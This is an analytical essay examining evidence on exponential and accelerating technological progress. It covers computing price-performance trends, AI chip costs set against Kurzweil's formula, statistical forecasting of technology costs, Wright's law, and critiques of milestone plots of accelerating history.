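In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested statistically whether progress had been exponential. They used a database by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee that covers storage, data transmission and calculation. For each, one series tracks performance, such as instructions per second, and another tracks performance per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy's team kept only the record-setting technologies so that gaps in the data on ordinary machines would matter less.

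They then fitted a family of curves that can grow faster or slower than an exponential:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

Here y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants fitted to the data. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls linearly to zero, producing a finite-time singularity. Differentiating the formula gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), so a λ of −0.1 is the same as an exponent of 1.1 in Moravec's equations. At that value, the doubling time shrinks by about 25 days every year. The model also allows errors at neighboring points to be correlated, because treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

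In all six series, λ was negative and the difference from zero was statistically significant, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a plain exponential for each. They then compared their hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two exponentials joined at a break, whose date they estimated from the data.

The broken exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra constants. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to show which curve describes the data best. The curves lie close together over the period with data and diverge enormously in the decades after it.

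This is good evidence that the growth rate was higher at the end of the record than at the beginning, but not that it was still rising at the end, since a single jump in the 1940s would also rule out a plain exponential. Nagy and colleagues nevertheless distrusted the broken exponential as a forecasting tool, because a trend that changed once could change again. Nordhaus had treated the 1940s as a technological revolution, but they did not interpret their own break dates that way.

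The hyperbola must fail before its singularity, but the estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues mention that the trend could break earlier because of physical limits on computing or the cost of a chip factory, which had been doubling every three years. Koh and Magee published their database in 2006, too early to show whether such a break had begun.

### What dividing by price does to a curve

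The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the double exponential is an artifact. He points out that Kurzweil finds one only when dividing performance by price. In Modis's view, performance follows a rising S-curve and price a falling one, and the ratio of two S-curves can resemble a double exponential for a while.

Suppose, for example, that processors become 40 percent faster every year, and that their price holds steady at first and later falls by 30 percent a year. Performance per dollar initially grows by 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years. Once prices are falling, it grows by a factor of 1.4/0.7 a year, which means it doubles annually. The doubling time has halved, although engineers are improving the processors no faster than before. The growth rate stops rising once the price decline settles at 30 percent, and it falls when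 either curve begins to level off. Modis notes that with other constants, the ratio grows more slowly than an exponential.

This is a sound warning about extrapolating a price-performance curve, but it can't fully explain the acceleration. Three of the six series that Nagy and colleagues tested do not involve price, and those grew faster than exponentially too. Their results do support another of Modis's objections, that the high correlation coefficients on Kurzweil's charts prove little, because several incompatible curves fit the same data closely.

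Modis holds that all natural growth follows S-curves. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about when the curves will level off. *Making AI Inevitable* also argues that Modis's faith in S-curves needs as much scrutiny as Kurzweil's faith in exponentials. This seems fair, because we can know that a curve must eventually flatten without knowing when.

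### Why progress slowed after about 2005

For several decades, shrinking transistors let chipmakers make them faster as well as fit more of them on a chip. A transistor with 70 percent of its former length and width took up half the area. Chipmakers could lower its voltage in the same proportion and run it about 40 percent faster while halving its power use. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors, each faster, without producing more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it in the 1970s.

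Dennard scaling ended around 2004, when lowering the voltage further would have made the transistors leak too much current. At the same voltage, a transistor with half the area that runs 40 percent faster uses about as much power as the old one, so the chip has to get rid of twice as much heat per square millimeter. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but stopped raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Rieber notes in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Kurzweil's 2005 book projected exponential growth in clock speed through 2016, based on a 2002 industry roadmap, and that actual speeds fell far short.

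Manufacturers put the extra transistors into additional cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. Two cores can do two independent jobs in the time it takes to do one, but they don't speed up a job in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and measured both effects. They matched chip prices to scores on a standard set of benchmark programs. Some of these programs measure how fast a processor finishes one task, and others measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. For graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, they used arithmetic operations per second. The table gives the resulting doubling times, in years, for performance per dollar.

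| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processors, many tasks (integer arithmetic) | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| General-purpose processors, one task (integer arithmetic) | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| GPUs | no data | 2.1 (from 2006) | 3.7 |

Progress slowed on every row. The last figure for single tasks is so uncertain that prices may not have fallen at all. For single tasks in floating-point arithmetic, which scientific programs use heavily, the price of performance rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that growing demand from AI and other heavy computing may have contributed, along with slower technical progress and the supply disruptions of the pandemic. Their table understates the price declines because it labels base-10 logarithms as percentages. It lists the average decline for general-purpose processors in 2000–2005 as 19.5 percent a year, but the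 correct figure is 36 percent.

Their benchmarks mainly cover high-end server chips, so the exact rates may not apply to phones or home computers. But improvement in other components slowed as well. Rieber reports that for 20 years, manufacturers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years. From 1998 they only doubled it every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once. Hard disks had become steadily cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011. Prices rose and then stayed comparatively flat.

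### A sixth paradigm or a new yardstick?

Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would become the sixth paradigm of computing. The industry instead turned mainly to parallel and specialized chips. Researchers began using GPUs, originally designed for graphics, for machine learning around 2010. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks and opened them to outside customers in 2018.

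This history resembles Kurzweil's account of paradigm shifts in one important way. GPUs were already being sold to video-game players when general-purpose processors ran into trouble, just as transistors were already in portable radios when vacuum tubes reached their limit. Money then moved to the technology that was still improving. An updated version of Kurzweil's chart in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), which runs through 2016, still describes computing power per dollar as doubling every year.

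However, Kurzweil's earlier paradigms used different physical devices, whereas a GPU is an integrated circuit made of silicon transistors, like the processor it replaces, and manufacturers shrink its transistors by the same methods. The earlier transitions also made nearly every kind of calculation cheaper. A transistor computer could run a payroll or simulate a bomb faster than a vacuum-tube computer could, but a GPU speeds up only work that programmers can divide into many similar pieces.

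How fast computing has improved therefore depends on how much of the world's computing runs on GPUs, which nobody has measured well. Coyle and Hampton calculated the rate for 2015 to 2022 under three assumptions about the GPU share, using the same chips and prices each time. If GPUs had reached 5 percent of the combined index by 2022, performance per dollar doubled every 16 years. With a 45 percent share, estimated from supercomputers, it doubled every five years. With a 50 percent share that had grown quickly, it doubled every 3.6 years.

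So the shift looks more like a change in what is measured than a sixth paradigm. Kurzweil made a similar change openly in 2001. His projections from 2000 onward count the calculations of neural networks, which he thought would come to dominate computing and would cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones. This is a reasonable way to judge progress toward AI, and Kurzweil anticipated the chips that followed. But it means the curve for the twenty-first century does not measure quite the same thing as the curve for the twentieth, which is based on 49 machines.

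### Kurzweil's formula and the chips of 2025

Kurzweil's formula can now be compared with the kind of hardware he had in mind. It gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 for 2000 and about 110 quadrillion for the start of 2026. The formula's growth rate at the start of 2026 is 2.2-fold a year, or a doubling every ten and a half months.

In *Chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the prices and sales of 24 kinds of AI chip. In the last quarter of 2025, the average dollar spent on these chips bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits, or binary digits, in each number the chip works on. Comparing this figure with the formula requires multiplying it by 1,000 and dividing by the number of bits in each number.

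Neural networks often work well with short, imprecise numbers, and a chip can process more of these at once than longer ones. Whether computing has improved at an accelerating rate therefore depends on the precision of the numbers used in the comparison.

| Bits per number | Calculations per second per $1,000, late 2025 | How many times higher the formula is | Year when the formula reaches the measured value |
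|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.4 × 10^13 | 2,500 | 2015 |
| 16 | 8.8 × 10^13 | 1,300 | 2016 |
| 8 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 630 | 2017 |
| 4 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 320 | 2018 |
| 1 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 79 | 2020 |

At 16 bits, actual chips are more than nine years behind the formula. They would still be almost six years behind if every operation on a single bit counted as a full calculation, which is far more generous than Kurzweil's own examples. Inflation explains a little of the gap. Kurzweil used dollars from about 2000, when $1,000 was worth nearly $1,900 in 2025 dollars, and adjusting for this narrows the gap about as much as halving the bits in each number.

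Other features of the comparison favor the chips. Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach, and counts only the price of the chip or module, whereas Kurzweil plotted whole machines. Nordhaus found that an $809 Dell computer in 2005 contained a $218 processor. The 32-bit row also favors the chips, since many AI chips handle long numbers much less efficiently than this simple division implies.

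The best chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, delivers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar, partly because Epoch AI priced it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than what a customer would pay. At 8-bit precision, it would still fall short of what the formula predicts by a factor of about 245.

Measured growth rates also depend on numerical precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures every GPU at 32 bits, which keeps old and new chips comparable but leaves out the faster, less precise formats that newer ones offer. If a chart instead counts operations in each chip's fastest format, a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can look like a fourfold improvement. These gains are real for neural networks that tolerate the loss of precision, but they can't continue for long. A 32-bit number can be halved only five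 times before a single bit is left, so shorter numbers can multiply the count by at most about 32. Coyle and Hampton found that the choice of format mattered less for the trend up to 2022, because they judged that GPU price-performance had improved at similar rates in the different formats.

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, adjusted for precision, grew about 49 percent a year between early 2023 and late 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). It grew 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A trend fitted to twelve quarters that include one such switch could easily mislead, but a longer comparison also gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years, with Nvidia's GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016. Under Kurzweil's formula, the improvement from 2016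 to 2025 would have been nearly 800-fold.

These figures rule out the formula's continued acceleration, but not exponential growth. Even the steady sixteen-month doubling in Kurzweil's 2024 book is slightly faster than the range Epoch AI found. Growth from the formula's value for 2000 to the 16-bit figure for 2025 implies an average doubling time of 1.7 years, longer than the 1.2 years the formula gave for 2000.

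The total amount of computing has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Most of the increase came from higher spending. In Epoch AI's price data, quarterly purchases rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together, these increased the computing power bought each quarter about 40-fold. Another sixteenfold rise over the same length of time would bring quarterly spending to almost $1 trillion.

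## How well can the progress of a technology be forecast?

Forecasters can predict the cost of an established technology one or two decades ahead, along with the likely size of their error. They measure how fast the cost has fallen and assume it will keep falling at that rate. This works for many technologies besides computers, but most improve far more slowly than computers do, and some don't improve at all.

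### How common is exponential improvement?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost data on 62 technologies for *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They found that beer and gas pipelines follow the same kind of curve as computer chips, but a much flatter one. They quote and disagree with Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

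Researchers at MIT reached a similar result for 28 technology domains. A domain is a set of devices that do the same job using the same body of knowledge, such as electric motors or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They used 71 measures of performance. According to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), these typically divide performance by price or another constraint, such as volume. For piston engines, one measure is watts per dollar, with 22 data points from 1896 to 1971. The table shows some of the rates that *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists for the 28 domains, with the doubling times those rates imply.

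| Domain | Improvement per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 22 |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 12 |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 10 |
| Solar power | 9.5% | 7.3 |
| Aircraft | 12.2% | 5.7 |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 2.4 |
| Processor chips | 36.3% | 1.9 |
| MRI | 47.5% | 1.5 |
| Optical data transmission | 65.1% | 1.1 |

These rates compound continuously, so at 65.1 percent performance nearly doubles in a year. The median rate across the 28 domains is about 15 percent, at which performance doubles about every four and a half years. In eight domains, performance doubles in two years or less. Four of these are outside computing and telecommunications: MRI, CT scanners, LED lighting and 3D printing. At the slow end, Barry and colleagues found that yields of hybrid corn rise by 1.2 to 2.4 percent a year, so they double every 29 to 58 years.

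Direct measurements like these cover less than 15 percent of US patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used citations between patents to estimate improvement rates for the rest. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, had already shown that domains with important patents that build on recent work tend to improve faster. Singh and colleagues used the centrality of a domain's patents, which is how often they lie on the citation paths that connect other patents. They calibrated this measure on 30 domains with known improvement rates and applied it to 1,757 domains, which together contain 97 percent of US patents.

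The average estimated improvement rate was 19 percent a year, and more than 60 percent of the domains had estimated rates below 12.5 percent. Only 201 domains, about one in nine, improved faster than integrated circuits. The slowest was mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9 percent. The fastest 20 all involved software.

These estimates are useful for comparing technologies, but they are weak evidence that progress is exponential, because the method assumes that it is. The highest estimates are also doubtful. The top one, 229 percent a year for managing computer networks, would mean almost a tenfold improvement every year, far faster than in any of the 28 measured domains.

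Other technologies have not become cheaper. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* that coal costs about as much today as in 1890, after adjusting for inflation. Its price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, without a trend. Electricity from new American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive, partly for social reasons. Solar panels came into use at almost the same time as nuclear power, but their price fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars.

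A defender of a universal law could object that coal is a commodity, not a technology, a distinction that *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also draws, but the price of coal still limits how cheap coal-fired electricity can become. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of that electricity, and a typical plant turns a third of the coal's energy into power. Doubling that share would be a major engineering advance, yet it would only halve the fuel bill, while the price of solar modules halves in about seven years. The objection also doesn't apply to nuclear power, which is a technology by any definition.

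### An 800-year trend in weapons

Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, report faster-than-exponential progress outside computing. They collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons, from the medieval longbow to the assault rifle. No single property rose steadily throughout, so they combined four: muzzle velocity V, effective range D, projectile mass M and rate of fire R. Their measure is proportional to

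V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39,

and its logarithm grows with the square of the time since 1200. On this curve, the measure doubled about every 180 years around 1300 and every 23 years around 2000.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Kott and colleagues chose the exponents to make the measure follow a smooth curve, and each type of curve they tried gave different exponents. Two exponentials joined at 1832 fitted slightly better on two of the three statistics they used, much as broken exponentials did for most of the computing series. They preferred the smooth curve partly because it is simpler. Even if the acceleration is real, it is slow. By 2000 the measure was growing at about 3 percent a year, roughly the rate for electric motors.

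The data across technologies therefore support a weaker law than Kurzweil's. Exponential improvement is common, including in fields that have little to do with information. But the MIT researchers found roughly constant yearly rates of improvement, whereas the strong form of the law of accelerating returns requires rising rates. Most of the data series are too short to rule out a slow rise. Based on the long computing records, Farmer and Lafond suspect that a constant rate is a good approximation only over about 50 years or less. Some technologies do not improve at all, so the claim that all technology accelerates is false. Kurzweil's narrower 2024 definition, which covers only information technologies, fits the evidence better.

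Nobody has fully explained why technologies improve at such different rates. Singh and colleagues mention two conjectures. The rate may depend on how performance changes with size, and it may depend on how strongly a device's parts affect one another. If a change to one part of an engine forces changes to ten others, engineers can use few of their new ideas. Better general-purpose tools, such as computers, would then help some technologies much more than others.

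### Cost as a random walk

The usual way to extrapolate an exponential trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of past costs. Farmer and Lafond instead treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average change in y per year), and n is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10 percent a year.

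Forecasts based on a trend line and on a random walk with drift differ in how they treat a surprise. Suppose a shortage of materials makes a product 30 percent more expensive. Someone who trusts the trend line expects the price to return to the line. In a random walk, the price has no tendency to return, and the next year's change starts from the new, higher level. Shocks therefore accumulate, and the forecast becomes less certain with each year further ahead, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

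In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes. Their average is simply the last logarithm minus the first, divided by m, because everything in between cancels out. A forecast for τ years ahead then has two sources of error. The future shocks contribute a variance of τK². The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster applies it for τ years, it contributes τ²K²/m. Adding the two gives

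expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The forecaster also has to estimate K, and doing so multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), a factor that matters only when there are few data. Most of the error comes from future shocks at short horizons and from the drift at long ones. The two contributions are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

Farmer and Lafond have 37 yearly changes in the price of a transistor, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Over 20 years, the logarithm should fall by 10, which means that a transistor becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times cheaper. The standard deviation of the error is

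0.24 × √(20 + 400/37) = 1.33,

which corresponds to a factor of e^1.33, or 3.8. About two times in three, the price should fall between 5,800-fold and 83,000-fold.

The next table repeats the calculation for other technologies in their data, again ignoring any link between one year's shock and the next.

| Technology | Drift | K | Yearly changes | Expected fall in 20 years | Error factor (one standard deviation) |
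|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 20 million-fold | 430 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 22,000-fold | 3.8 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 7.4-fold | 2.3 |
| Geothermal electricity | −0.05 | 0.02 | 25 | 2.7-fold | 1.1 |
| Beer (Japan) | −0.03 | 0.05 | 17 | 1.8-fold | 1.4 |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable. Across the sample, K, the measure of unpredictability, is roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this. They suggest that investors may have to accept more risk to get faster progress, or that fast progress amplifies fluctuations.

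When a technology's cost falls quickly, however, even a large error in forecasting the cost can shift the date at which it reaches a given price by only a few years. Transistors become 3.8 times cheaper in less than three years, so a cost forecast that is wrong by that factor puts the date off by less than three years. Solar modules get cheaper more slowly, so a smaller error factor of 2.3 amounts to more than eight years. This favors Moravec's and Kurzweil's method of using price-performance to predict when machines will arrive, provided that the trend continues and they know how much computation the machines need.

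### Testing the method on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting. They used six consecutive years of a technology's costs to forecast its cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Then they moved the starting point forward by a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise so that they could pool results for products as different as transistors, chemicals and beer.

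The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. One explanation is that good and bad years come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond let 63 percent of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon. With this correction, the error factor for a 20-year transistor forecast rises from 3.8 to about six.

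The carry-over was set at 63 percent because that value reproduced the forecast errors. The carry-over measured in the individual series averaged only about 25 percent, so the model may be missing something. Even so, a single adjustable number that works for thousands of forecasts is a considerable success. Forecasts based on up to 16 yearly changes were more accurate than those based on five, as one would expect if rates of improvement are fairly stable. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

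The choice of technologies makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including gasoline, American corn and nuclear electricity. They used each technology's whole history to decide, which a forecaster partway through that history could not have done. Experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three for several decades. A test that includes only technologies whose costs fell can't show how often trend forecasters would make such mistakes.

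The remaining sample is also lopsided, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. Many of their data series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop just before the 1973 oil crisis made the raw materials for many chemicals much more expensive. Many of the series are only 15 or 20 years long.

A break in the trend can cause a much larger error than the formula suggests. For hard disks, the forecast from the data is a 330-fold fall in price over ten years. If prices instead stayed constant for the decade, the forecast would be wrong by more than three standard deviations, even allowing for shocks that carry over. After the 2011 floods in Thailand, prices were much closer to constant than to the forecast.

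Kurzweil's formula and the 16-bit performance of AI chips in late 2025 differ by a factor of 1,300. By the same arithmetic, if computing is as noisy as the transistor series, a typical error after 25 years is a factor of about eight, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Time or production?

Moore's law, in its general form, relates cost only to the date, while Wright's law relates it to cumulative production. After studying airplane manufacturing, Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

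Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas by using earlier data to forecast later data that were already known. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, was less accurate over short periods. One that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they excluded it from the final comparison. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

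In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the comparison for 51 technologies, using a random walk for both laws. They gave Wright's law the actual figures for future production, a large advantage that a real forecaster would not have. Even so, it did only slightly better than Moore's law.

In 1979, the economist Devendra Sahal explained why cost can follow Wright's law, falling by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, whatever makes the product cheaper. If cost falls at a constant rate c while cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, production doubles every (ln 2)/g years, and in that time cost is multiplied by 2^(−c/g). For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues found that cost fell by 12.1 percent a year while cumulative production grew by 31.8 percent. The ratio c/g is 0.38, and 2^(−0.38)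 is 0.77, so each doubling comes with a 23 percent fall in cost. They got the same figure by fitting Wright's law directly.

Data could distinguish the two laws if production grew very unevenly, but adding up all past production smooths out the fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this effect. It implies that if annual production grows by 10 percent on average, with random swings of 10 percentage points, cumulative production grows at the same average rate with swings of only about 2.2 points, so it rises almost steadily with time.

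Wartime disruptions to production make it easier to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Singh and colleagues cite a later study of military products in the Second World War, in which Lafond and others attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to a trend over time. Lower costs can also increase production, since cheaper products usually sell better.

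The difference matters for policy. If Wright's law describes a cause, governments can make a technology cheaper by paying for more of it, whereas under Moore's law buying more would not speed the decline in cost. The difference also matters for the law of accelerating returns, because under Wright's law costs fall exponentially over time only while production grows exponentially. Suppose an industry has already made ten years' worth of output at its present rate and then stops growing. The next doubling of cumulative production takes 10 years, the one after that 20, and the next 40. A saturated market would therefore slow progress, even if manufacturers learned as much from each doubling as before.

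### How the solar forecasts turned out

Farmer and Lafond used prices up to 2013 to predict that the price of solar modules would keep falling by about 10 percent a year. They estimated a chance of about 5 percent that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. For 2025, their formula gives a median price of 25 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a two-thirds chance of a price between 11 and 56 cents.

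Prices fell faster than the median forecast. In 2025 Chinese manufacturers were selling standard modules for roughly 10 US cents per watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. This is about one and a half standard deviations below the median, but within the forecast's 95 percent range. The formula gives about a one in 15 chance of a price that low. The comparison somewhat overstates the error, because a glut had depressed Chinese prices and buyers in some other countries paid much more.

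Nagy and colleagues had forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems instead. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Their forecast is harder to check because the cost also depends on sunshine, interest rates and installation. Farmer and Lafond note that the rest of the system had fallen in cost more slowly than the modules.

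Extrapolating the growth of solar power itself worked much worse. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if past growth continued, solar energy could supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2025 solar panels supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy consumption. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Module prices fell faster than their past trend, while the use of solar power grew more slowly than its past trend. Wright's law alone would predict the opposite.

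### What a cost trend cannot predict

All these methods require a technology that already exists and a unit that stays comparable over time. A kilowatt-hour is a good unit, but a television set is a poor one, because sets have improved so much that their falling price understates the progress. A forecaster in 1940 could not have predicted the invention of the transistor from any price series. Forecasting costs successfully is therefore compatible with the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that we cannot predict the future growth of our own knowledge.

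People who try to pick important inventions in advance have a worse record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the breakthrough technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose, and finds that the magazine forecast poorly. The article suggests that the editors put too much weight on scientific advances and might have done better by watching components that were already improving rapidly, such as lasers and integrated circuits.

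Cost trends can sometimes help predict when people will adopt a technology for a particular use. In *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, Benson and Magee (2018) compared the cost of sending music and video over the internet with the cost of mailing CDs and DVDs. They proposed that adoption takes off around when the new method becomes as cheap as the old one, and their two cases broadly supported this. They also distinguished the S-curve of adoption, which levels off when nearly everyone has the product, from the performance curve, which may continue to rise exponentially.

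But to use this method, an analyst first has to think of the new use and identify what it will replace. Benson and Magee chose their two cases after the internet had already transformed both businesses. Their prices for data transmission go back to 1983, when an analyst could have extrapolated the falling cost without guessing that people would watch films over the network.

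## Has human history as a whole accelerated?

Over the long run, human history has accelerated. World population and economic output grew far faster in the twentieth century than in any earlier one. But both growth rates peaked in the third quarter of that century, and nobody knows how smoothly they had risen before then. Kurzweil's plots of great events are weak evidence for a much longer and more regular acceleration, because an author looking back from the present could produce nearly the same plots even if the pace of change had been constant.

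### Fifteen lists of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plotted major turning points from the first life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. For example, about 2,500 years separate the invention of writing from Greek democracy and the Buddha, but only 125 years separate the steam engine from modern physics.

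Anyone can draw such a line by picking suitable events. Kurzweil replies that many lists of events agree. He added a second plot with 15 lists, including those from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer.

Modis objected that all these data came from two of his own articles and that the lists were not independent. He had collected 14 of them. Boyer had sent events without dates, so Modis supplied the dates. Another list contained Modis's own guesses, made after he had studied the other twelve. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of 13 of the others. Modis slightly overstated his case, because *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, Kurzweil's notes on the first plot, cites more than twenty other sources, mostly papers on fossils and early humans. But the objection holds for the second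 plot, which is the basis for the claim that many lists agree.

The lists are weakest for recent history. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) notes that only one of the twelve outside lists, Sagan's, covered the twentieth century. Modis wrote his own list partly to fill this gap, so the most recent part of the plot depends heavily on one person's choices.

Sagan's list also shows how a timeline's layout can affect an author's choice of events. He compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, so each second represents about 475 years. His eleven entries from the first Egyptian dynasties to the present are 400 to 500 years apart, or roughly one per second. Taken literally, they show no acceleration in almost 5,000 years. Modis was probably right to blame the calendar's coarse units, but a logarithmic timeline can influence an author's choices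 just as strongly.

### A constant pace that looks like acceleration

Suppose that one event has happened every year for the past 100,000 years, and that all of these events are equally important. An author who has room for only five wants to cover the whole period and still include something recent, so she picks the events from 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years ago.

| Years ago | Years until the next event on the list |
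|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 10 | |

Each gap is 90 percent of the event's age, so the points fall exactly on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, even though the pace of events never changed. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the general argument. If events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of age, the ratio between the ages of neighboring events is constant, so the gap after each event is proportional to that event's age. In Modis's data, this proportionality accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the gaps.

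The post suggests that someone writing in 1600 would have found as many great events in the previous century as we find in the twentieth, whereas a modern author might reduce them all to "the Reformation". If so, people in every period will think that history is speeding up toward their own time. Kevin Kelly makes a similar point on his blog The Technium, arguing that the singularity always appears at about the present on such graphs. In 1909, Henry Adams calculated that thought would reach its limit in 1921.

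The agreement between lists doesn't solve this recency problem, because they were all written at roughly the same time. A better test would compare lists from different centuries. Old and new lists should point to the same date if history has really accelerated toward it, whereas each should point to roughly when it was written if the pattern comes from recency.

Kurzweil's first plot stopped about 30 years before his book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called this extension invalid because a logarithmic axis that counts backward from the present cannot continue into the future. He said he had meant the plot to show only that the pace had increased in the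 past. He is right about the axis, but then the milestones can't help to date the Singularity, and the recency problem casts doubt on the past acceleration he still sees in them.

Modis had raised the problem himself in a 2012 book chapter, over its editor's objections. When someone told him to add Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have thought so. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now argues that the problem is small because people do not forget the very greatest events, and because his forecasts depend mainly on six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for any of them to have been lost. This is a reasonable defense of those six events, but it also means that a forecast supposedly based on 700,000 years of history depends mainly on six dates.

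### Modis's S-curve

Modis used the milestones to argue that change is about to slow down. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds to the world multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones on his list are equally important, so that

complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone.

A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap. Modis did not measure complexity in any other way, so his curves describe only the gaps between dates.

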